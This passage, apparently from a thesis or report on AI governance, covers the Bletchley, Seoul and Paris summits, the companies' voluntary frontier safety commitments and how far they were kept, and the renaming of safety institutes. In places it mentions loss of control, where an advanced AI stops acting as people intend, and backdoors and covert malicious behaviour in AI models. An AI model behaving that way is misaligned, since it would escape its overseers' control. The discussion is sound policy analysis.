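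The political lessons apply to AI better than the technical ones, because they concern how states treat one another. If the leading AI countries propose controls that leave their own lead intact, others will probably respond as Moscow did in 1946. Hatz notes that plans for a club of advanced states with control over chips invite the same criticism as the nuclear regime, that it divides states into tiers. The choice of forum also matters. The Security Council has discussed AI since 2023, and the climate record suggests that many developing countries will object if it tries to go beyond discussion.

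Another problem with the NPT is that its duties are exact for states without nuclear weapons and vague for states that have them. An AI agreement would have the same flaw if most countries accepted inspections or limits on chips while the two or three leaders promised in good faith to share benefits and restrain themselves. Its drafters could add amounts, dates and an inspector to the leaders' promises, but the leaders would then be less willing to sign, which is presumably why Article VI has none of these.

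## Bletchley Park and Seoul, 2023 and 2024: AI as a catastrophic risk

In July 2023 Britain chaired the UN Security Council's first debate on AI. But it chose to negotiate at a summit, where the host decides who comes and what they discuss. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. Britain and South Korea ran a second summit in Seoul in May 2024.

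### How Britain set the scope

Weeks before the delegates arrived, the UK government set the summit's scope in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants. It limited the meeting to "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, plus a few narrower systems with dangerous abilities. It focused on two risks from these systems. One was misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The other was loss of control, in which an advanced system stops acting as people intend. The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to national governments and existing bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

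The word "frontier" came from industry. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which defined frontier models as those that exceed the most advanced existing ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the term "excludes the existing models from governance". The British definition partly met this objection, because it covered models that "match or exceed" the best current ones. The government still adopted the industry's term in September, when it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

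Sunak also had a national reason to hold the summit. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI safety. With Google DeepMind in London and strong universities, Britain had more to offer in testing models than in areas such as financing data centres.

### What the declaration asked for

On the first day of the Bletchley Park summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It opens with two paragraphs on the benefits of AI for health, education, food security and the climate. The governments do not discuss frontier models until the fourth paragraph, where they warn of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

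The elements of securitization are all present, but in a weak form. The referent object is vague, since the declaration treats everyone as at risk and doesn't mention extinction or survival. The referent subject, the source of the danger, is the models' capabilities, which may do harm through misuse or problems of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The governments named no hostile state or group. They called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks and how to address them.

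The measures are also mild, with no deadlines or numerical targets. Governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to make "risk-based policies" at home, while accepting that national approaches would differ. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans.

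Leaving cyberattacks by states out of the discussion probably helped to hold the group together. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted that delegates discussed cyberattacks only by non-state actors. In Washington, many people working on AI and cybersecurity worried mainly about China. Frank thought an argument between rivals would have been out of place after Britain had gone to such trouble to invite China.

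### Threat, risk or a failed move

Britain warned of catastrophe before the Bletchley summit but asked for no exceptional measures. The summit was therefore not a failed securitization, because other governments had no such request to refuse. In a speech on 26 October 2023, Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also said that he did not want to be alarmist and that Britain would not rush to regulate. The summit's five official objectives were a shared understanding of the risks, a process for further talks, suitable measures by individual organisations, joint research and a demonstration of AI's benefits.

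Bletchley is better described as risk-based than threat-based framing on all three of Morsut and Rhinard's signs. The declaration's language is about uncertainty and evaluation, scientists and testers gained authority, and the tools were evaluations and thresholds. Delegates did not think the danger was imminent. According to the summit's summary, which Frank quotes, current systems are "relatively easily controlled" and pose no existential risk. Bletchley succeeded as a risk-based move because governments as far apart as the United States, China, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia accepted that frontier models could do catastrophic harm. The threat-based move, with its claim about extinction, came from campaigners and scientists. Governments took up the subject but did not adopt their demands.

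President Biden's executive order came closest to an exceptional measure. He signed it two days before the summit and based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Frank points out that the order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. The summit cannot have caused this duty, which the United States imposed before the declaration.

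### Who came, who drafted and who agreed

The countries that attended the Bletchley summit were not exactly those that joined its declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 27 governments besides the host as confirmed attendees. New Zealand is on the list but joined the declaration only in October 2024, while Chile joined at once without being on the list. Frank counted nine participating countries that were not in the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, including China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. In that respect, the summit was broader than the forums where rich countries had been discussing AI.

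The table counts the countries that agreed to the Bletchley text and to the two main texts from Seoul. It leaves out the European Union, which joined all three.

| Region | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| North America (US and Canada) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Africa | 3 | 0 | 3 |
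| Middle East, with Türkiye | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Rest of Asia | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Oceania | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 28 | 10 | 27 |

Africa has 54 states, and three of them agreed to the Bletchley text. No Caribbean or Pacific island state did.

Influence over the drafting is harder to measure. Sunak's two representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began talking to governments and leading AI companies in September, after Britain had chosen the subject. No public record shows which governments proposed or changed wording. The declaration welcomes help for developing countries to build AI capacity, but that passage includes no funding, programme or deadline, and it is separate from the agenda on frontier risk.

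On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, which did not include China, discussed how governments could test new models before release. The same group later adopted the Seoul Declaration.

### The complaint about present harms

On the first day of the summit, US Vice-President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London. She used the language of existential risk to challenge the summit's agenda, describing an elderly person who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm and asking, "is that not existential for him?"

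Many civil rights groups and trade unions went further. According to Frank, they thought powerful companies had captured the idea of AI safety and that attention to future models would draw effort away from discrimination and job losses. Most of the civil society organisations in town met at the British Library because they had no invitation to the summit. The complaint about exclusion is fair but incomplete, because the guest list included 46 academic and civil society bodies, among them the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, two of the best-known critics of present harms. It also included 40 industry bodies, half of them with headquarters in the United States, by UKTN's count.

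The organisers answered that other forums already dealt with bias and misinformation, and that the summit had to be focused and limited to about 100 people to get anywhere. They also pointed out that the United States and China had both agreed to the declaration, which the UK government (2023) stressed at the start of its press release. On this view, a wider agenda would have brought in disputes over censorship, privacy and labour that would have prevented the two countries from signing the same text.

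This defence is only partly convincing. In 2019 the G20, to which both countries belong, endorsed broad AI principles that covered fairness and human-centred values. A narrow agenda was therefore not needed to get both countries to agree to one document, though it may have been needed for one about catastrophic risk. The declaration is also wider than the agenda. Its third paragraph lists fairness, bias, privacy and human rights and calls all of them "critically important". The critics lost out mainly on discussion time and follow-up work, and less on the wording.

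Open models caused another dispute, which matters more to poorer countries. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), participants granted that models anyone can download help research and transparency, but warned that nobody can withdraw one after release. A developing country that hopes to adapt a free model to its own languages would see this caution as an obstacle, and such countries had few representatives at the summit to say so.

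### Seoul: companies accept the detailed duties

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the text that leaders of the same ten countries and the EU agreed on 21 May 2024. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers of 27 countries promised the next day to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, such as the point at which a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. China took part in the summit but did not join this statement. Eight governments that joined, including Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, are missing from the list of participants in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), so the statement's supporters and the summit's participants were not the same group.

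The detailed promises came from sixteen companies. Nine were American, two each came from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Canada, China and France. Four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full text, in which the companies undertake to do eight things:

1. Assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
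2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close each model comes.
3. Explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds, including how they will protect unreleased model weights.
4. Set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, they will not develop or deploy it at all.
5. Keep investing in their ability to do all this.
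6. Assign roles, responsibilities and resources inside the company.
7. Tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or give away commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.
8. Explain how outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing risks, "if at all".

Each company also had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, which gave it about nine months.

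The commitments are far more precise than anything a government accepted at either summit, and a company that kept the fourth promise might have to abandon its main product. But the companies choose the thresholds, so they decide how much risk of catastrophe is too much for everyone, and the governments that announced the commitments are not parties to them. The owners of the technology took on the exact duties at Seoul, which the nuclear powers did not do in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they wrote their own terms. Of the four points that make a measure binding, the commitments do fairly well only on precision. They create no legal obligation, appoint nobody to check compliance and carry no penalty.

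Seeking commitments from companies had advantages. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, could sign although its government stayed out of the ministerial statement, and a treaty on the same points would have taken years. But the arrangement does badly on inclusion, because the commitments give a special role to "home governments", those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. These governments may help define thresholds and receive information that the public does not. In May 2024 there were six of them, none in Africa or Latin America, so a Kenyan official worried about a model that Kenyans use every day has no such role.

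### How far the companies kept their word

The deadline in the Seoul commitments had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the commitments cannot explain those. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and others published theirs within days of the Paris summit in February 2025, and that timing is hard to explain without the commitments. Even so, The Midas Project (2025), an American group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the sixteen companies that signed had fallen short when the deadline arrived.

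By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only nine included capability thresholds, which are the core of the second promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices.

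A company can publish a safety framework without committing to much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54, so most companies could have done much better by adopting practices already in use. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development. Several companies measured their risk against that of competitors, which would let all of them lower their standards together. The scores rate documents, not conduct, and a new field cannot be expected to match aviation. The vague wording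 is a more serious problem than the low scores, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has broken a promise phrased that way.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer tested a model. It published a six-page card about three weeks later and a longer report in June. Google told TIME that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after release, according to a forum post, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. In August sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter calling this a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the institute and other outsiders had tested the model.

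Both sides had a case. The letter, in PauseAI's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), relies on the eighth promise, under which companies explain how outsiders take part. But that promise has no deadline, and the one on testing before release includes outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The lawmakers seem to have noticed these gaps, since they asked Google to set a timetable for its reports and to define "deployment" as the moment the public gets access. A month earlier, a member of parliament had asked the government for its own assessment. The minister, Feryal Clark, answered that Britain expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). Because the pledge was voluntary, the government could do little more.

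The most serious retreat was from the fourth promise. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when they approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that its panel of graders included several researchers who share its worries. But the changes are in the companies' published documents, so the finding does not depend on the graders' opinions.

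It is less clear whether these companies broke the Seoul commitments. The text allows their approaches to "evolve" as long as they explain the change in public, so a company can weaken its pause pledge this way and stay within the letter of what it signed. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification, which does look like a breach.

By June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had still not published a framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had never signed. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in their own safeguards. It added that it is also dangerous for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone.

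Sixteen companies made an older set of voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, and their record helps to show what drives compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that the six highest scorers, each with at least 66 per cent, were the six signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Companies that signed first also scored better, which the paper attributes to business practices that already fitted the commitments. This supports the view that pledges mostly record what willing companies would have done anyway. The rush of frameworks before the Paris summit suggests that pledges can also change what companies do, but it is evidence only about publishing a framework, which was the easy part.

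Governments have kept using voluntary commitments. By early October 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, had signed a new joint commitment at the White House that adds external audits and board oversight, according to a Korean news report (유, 2026, *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대*). The audits would provide the checking that the Seoul commitments lacked. In December several of the same companies signed ten principles for responsible development, which a British foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

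### The safety institutes

The summits also moved authority to experts. At Bletchley the British government launched what it described to Parliament as the world's first AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models and researches their safety. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Britain put it in the science ministry. The United States announced its own institute the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that sets measurement standards. Neither government chose an intelligence agency or a defence ministry, which again fits treating AI as a risk better than treating it as a threat, although both later renamed their institutes and gave them a stronger focus on national security.

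In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the ten countries and the EU agreed to coordinate this work, and the institutes formed an international network. When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, Kenya was its only African member. Most countries have no laboratory that can test a frontier model, so membership would be of little use to them.

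The institutes have expertise but little power, since they see a model before release only if its developer agrees. Four major developers promised such access at Bletchley, but three had not yet given it by April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The case of Gemini 2.5 Pro a year later suggests that access still depended on the company. New agreements are also voluntary. *South Korea Joins OpenAI's AI Security Alliance as 4th Nation* (2026) reports that South Korea's institute signed a memorandum in June 2026 with OpenAI, whose earlier partners were the United States, Britain and Japan. They will work on ways to evaluate AI security, including tests that reflect Korean language and society. A government without South Korea's market or technical staff would find it harder to get such a deal.

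### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also backed a "State of the Science" report and asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. An interim version came out in time for Seoul. The first full edition, titled *International AI Safety Report*, appeared in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first edition. Thirty countries, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD.

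The report summarises research on general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations. The scientists who write it have the final word on its content, whereas governments approve the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line. This gives the scientists more independence, but a government that dislikes a finding can more easily say that it never agreed to it. The United Nations has since created its own scientific panel on AI, with members from a wider range of countries.

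Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, according to the first edition, with some finding it implausible and others expecting it. This gave campaigners weaker support for urgent action than they had hoped for. The report is also much broader than the summit that commissioned it. Besides misuse and malfunction, it covers effects on jobs, privacy, copyright and the environment, and the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries. Britain had kept several of these subjects off the summit's agenda in November 2023, fourteen months before the report came out.

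## Paris, February 2025, and the British and American turn to national security

France hosted the third summit in February 2025 and shifted its focus from catastrophic risk to investment. Three days after it ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name in June. The governments were moving in different directions rather than making a single retreat from safety. France and most of its guests adopted the development framing, while Britain and the United States kept some of the dangers discussed at Bletchley Park and recast them as threats to their national security.

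### An investment summit

The AI Action Summit met in the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February, with India as co-host. Britain had limited its summit to about 100 people, while France hosted more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. In CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli lists the themes as investment, culture, the environment and wider access to AI, including in the Global South. Caroli thinks the large attendance made agreement harder but helped France attract money.

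President Emmanuel Macron announced that investors had committed 109 billion euros to AI in France over the next few years. Much of the money was to come from foreign investors, including the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian firm Brookfield, and to pay for data centres. Macron promoted France's nuclear power stations with the line "plug baby, plug!", mocking President Trump's enthusiasm for drilling. The next day Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised 50 billion euros on top of the 150 billion that a group of European companies and investors had pledged.

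These were only promises, but they indicate the priorities. The summit's main public-interest AI project, also meant to help poorer countries, was a foundation called Current AI, which opened with about 400 million dollars. The French investment total was more than 250 times as large. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned the summit against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", according to the United Nations. Competition between European governments for data centres does little for the have-nots, even though the development framing covers both that competition and help for poorer countries.

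In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, who both work on managing AI risks, described how France treated safety at the Paris summit. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The organisers gave little room to the International AI Safety Report, which scientists had finished in time for the summit. They also left the Seoul commitments out of the programme, although sixteen companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by then. According to CSIS, none of the companies presented a framework at the summit, and they used the stage to launch products. The Seoul text had appointed nobody to check compliance, so the Paris summit was the one occasion when governments could have publicly asked the companies what they had done.

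Discussion of loss of control moved to the roughly 100 side events. At the same time, China announced a new body in answer to calls for a Chinese safety institute, though it works differently from the British and American institutes.

### What 58 countries signed

The statement on inclusive and sustainable AI (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) has six priorities: access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation without market concentration, jobs, the environment, and international coordination. The signatories reported that they had launched the public-interest platform, welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and recognised the need for a network of observatories on jobs.

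The Paris statement covers safety in one short paragraph. The signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The only danger they promise to keep addressing is the one that false or manipulated content poses to "information integrity". The statement does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, or use the word "frontier". It has no legal force, deadlines or penalties, and nobody checks compliance. The same was true at Bletchley, but governments there at least agreed on which danger they were trying to understand.

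Paris did better on numbers. The table counts countries only, and treats Armenia and Cyprus as European.

| Region | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Paris statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 9 | 34 |
| North America (US and Canada) | 2 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 4 |
| Africa | 3 | 7 |
| Middle East, with Türkiye | 4 | 1 |
| Rest of Asia | 7 | 9 |
| Oceania | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 28 | 58 |

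The European Union and the African Union Commission also signed. Other sources give slightly higher totals, up to 61 countries according to Climate Action, perhaps because some governments joined late.

The number of signatories doubled from Bletchley to Paris, but 26 of the 36 new signatory countries were European and only nine were from the Global South. Six governments that had agreed to the Bletchley text did not sign in Paris: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Britain and the United States. No Caribbean or Pacific island state signed either text. So the development framing widened participation, and Africa's share of the signatories rose from 11 to 12 per cent.

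The framing also lost the summit support among people who had welcomed Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS they were considering calling for an end to the summits and working through the UN and other existing bodies instead.

### Why Washington and London refused

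The American government did not explain its refusal, the Law Gazette noted, but its reasons are fairly easy to infer. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier and revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day.

Britain's reasons for not signing are less clear. Downing Street said that the statement did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), and denied that it was following Washington. Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), gave a member of the House of Lords the same explanation in writing, saying that the government had agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and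 too little on the "harder questions around national security". Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

The text supports the British complaint, since it doesn't mention national security. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*) that he found it hard to see what the government disagreed with. CEPA, an American think tank that works on European policy, reports that Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration a year later. That declaration doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety" and refers to security only in passing. If Britain refused to sign in Paris because security was thinly covered, it should have refused in New Delhi too. Perhaps the British government did not want to sign without the Americans. RUSI's contributors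 suggested, more kindly, that Britain was defending the Bletchley legacy. Britain's renaming of its AI institute that week fits parts of both explanations.

### Vance's speech

JD Vance, the American vice-president, said on the second day that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that the government would avoid excessive regulation, that American systems would be free of ideological bias, and that workers would gain. He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He criticised the EU's laws on online content and data protection, and warned that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

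Vance also made an argument against safety rules that is worth considering. He said that those who ask for them most eagerly are often companies that already dominate the market, so politicians should ask whether a rule would protect the public or the company. Civil rights groups had complained similarly at the time of the Bletchley summit that powerful companies had captured the idea of AI safety. But those groups wanted stricter rules on harms that people were already suffering, while Vance wanted fewer rules.

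Near the end of his speech, Vance turned to security. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, military intelligence and propaganda. His government would protect American AI and chips from theft and "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He told other governments that buying subsidised technology from such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but his references to surveillance cameras and 5G equipment left little doubt that he meant it.

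Vance's speech was a threat-based securitizing move. The referent object was America's lead and the security of its partners, and the referent subject was a rival state. The speech hardly presented AI itself as a danger, whereas Britain's speeches before Bletchley had presented models as the danger and had not mentioned a hostile state. Vance had at least two audiences. American officials were already acting on such claims, since the United States had controlled exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Foreign governments were less receptive, and most of those in the hall signed a statement that China had also signed.

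Europeans mostly responded by talking about growth. Von der Leyen, who spoke after Vance had left, said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". According to the German broadcaster DW, Macron also wanted to cut red tape but argued that people would not trust AI without some regulation.

### Three bodies drop "safety"

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of defence and foreign ministers. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud and make images of child sexual abuse. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and work with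 the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of an intelligence agency.

The institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. In November 2023 the government had said the institute would explore everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, so eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure. Kyle denied this and said the work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better described what the team had always done and that his department handled bias elsewhere.

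Kyle was mostly right about the institute's work. The institute had concentrated on severe risks from the start, and it stayed in the science ministry. Kyle also kept loss of control among its concerns, telling Parliament that the danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In July 2025 the institute launched a fund of about 15 million pounds for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. But what was to be protected had changed. Kyle spoke of protecting British citizens, their allies and "our democratic way of life", while the Bletchley text had treated everyone as at risk.

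The AI Now Institute, an American research group, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain would turn to military uses of frontier AI, and warned that these models have security flaws (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, 2025). An institute that tests models for the armed forces may find it harder to tell the public that those models are unsafe.

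The American change went further. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the new body six tasks:

- develop guidelines for the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards;
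- make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons;
- compare the abilities of American and "adversary" AI systems;
- look for security flaws, backdoors and covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems;
- work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies;
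- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and help to secure American dominance of international standards.

Testing for weapons and cyberattacks was not new, since Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had already made the institute the government's main contact with developers for such tests. The last task was new, and it matters most for international governance because an agency that had worked with foreign governments on common safety tests now also had orders to resist their rules. Loss of control is missing from the list, since "demonstrable risks" leaves little room for dangers that nobody has yet observed. Covert behaviour by an AI system appears only as a property of adversaries' models, although scientists who worry about it do not think it depends on the developer's country.

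Experts disagreed about how much the renaming meant. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, called it "a deeper change in national priorities", from long-term risk and accountability to speed and competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" on behalf of an American advocacy group. Both were partly right, because the testing programme survived but the purpose of its results changed. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and found that they lagged behind American models and were easier to hijack.

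The institutes' international network was the last to change its name. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in November 2024, its ten members said they wanted to advance AI safety, help people understand the risks and suggest solutions. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

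| | British institute | American institute | International network |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, December 2025 |
| What came in | Crime; closer work with defence and cyber agencies | Rivals' models; opposition to foreign regulation | Focus on methods of testing |
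| What went out | Bias and misinformation | Dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated | The stated aim of AI safety |
| What stayed | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, voluntary testing | Cooperation between technical experts |

The network's name frames AI as a matter of ordinary politics, and its members now present testing partly as a way to spread AI. The British AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives the aim as building trust and supporting "confident adoption". The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that the members have since met in Seoul and published a document on good practice. The dull name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to keep taking part, but it left no international body of governments with the safety of frontier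 models as its declared purpose.

### The institutes in late 2026

By November 2026 the American institute had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that the government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and that his successor had resigned after a few months. It also said that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had begun to ask why in August. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

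Some critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress findings that displeased the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring more attention and money to the centre, whose budget of 10 million dollars a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

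Bigo advises watching routines and budgets instead of speeches. By that standard, the American change has been much larger than the British one, both in where officials report and in what they publish, although Britain made the sharper turn to security in 2025 in name. The American change also affects other countries, because most governments can't test frontier models themselves and depend on what the few capable institutes make public.

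The two cases also offer different evidence on whether framing affects policy. In the United States, the new language and new tasks both followed within months of an election, so the change of government is enough to explain them. In Britain, a change of government does not explain the timing of the renaming, because Labour had already governed for seven months. The language changed there, but most of the work did not. Relations with Washington, a wish to sound friendly to business and growing attention to defence in Europe could all have played a part. Kyle announced the renaming and an agreement with Anthropic on AI in public services in the same press release.

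### Counting the language of threat and risk

The best attempt to measure whether American officials talked about AI as a matter of national security before 2025 is a study by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells. They collected 25 texts from American government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and two news outlets, CNN and the *New York Times*. They started with codes taken from securitization theory, such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary", and added more after a first reading, for a total of thirty. They then tagged passages with these codes and counted how often each one appeared and which ones appeared together.

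"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had only 383. Writers tended to link risk with rules and adversaries with armed force. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once, while "militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times.

The sharpest contrast is between a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI and defence, and Biden's executive order of October 2023. Militarization made up 10.67 per cent of all codings in the commission's report and 1.60 per cent in the order. Regulation made up 3.34 per cent in the report and 20.32 per cent in the order, where "risk" alone accounted for 42.24 per cent. A 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, had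 a still higher share of militarization codings, 43.7 per cent.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that an institution's mandate shapes its language, so a security commission writes about adversaries while the White House writes about a policy problem. They also suggest that the party in power matters, because most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they call this second idea inconclusive. An order Trump signed in December 2020 on federal agencies' use of AI mostly used the language of risk.

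Scientists spoke differently from both. Most statements from technical organisations treated humanity as the thing to protect, used words such as "global" and "catastrophic", and called on countries to cooperate. Even writers who rejected talk of extinction described AI's dangers as global. One exception was a long 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment firm, which sought to protect the "free world" and named China as the main threat. Project 2025, a programme that conservative groups wrote for the next Republican president, took a similar line.

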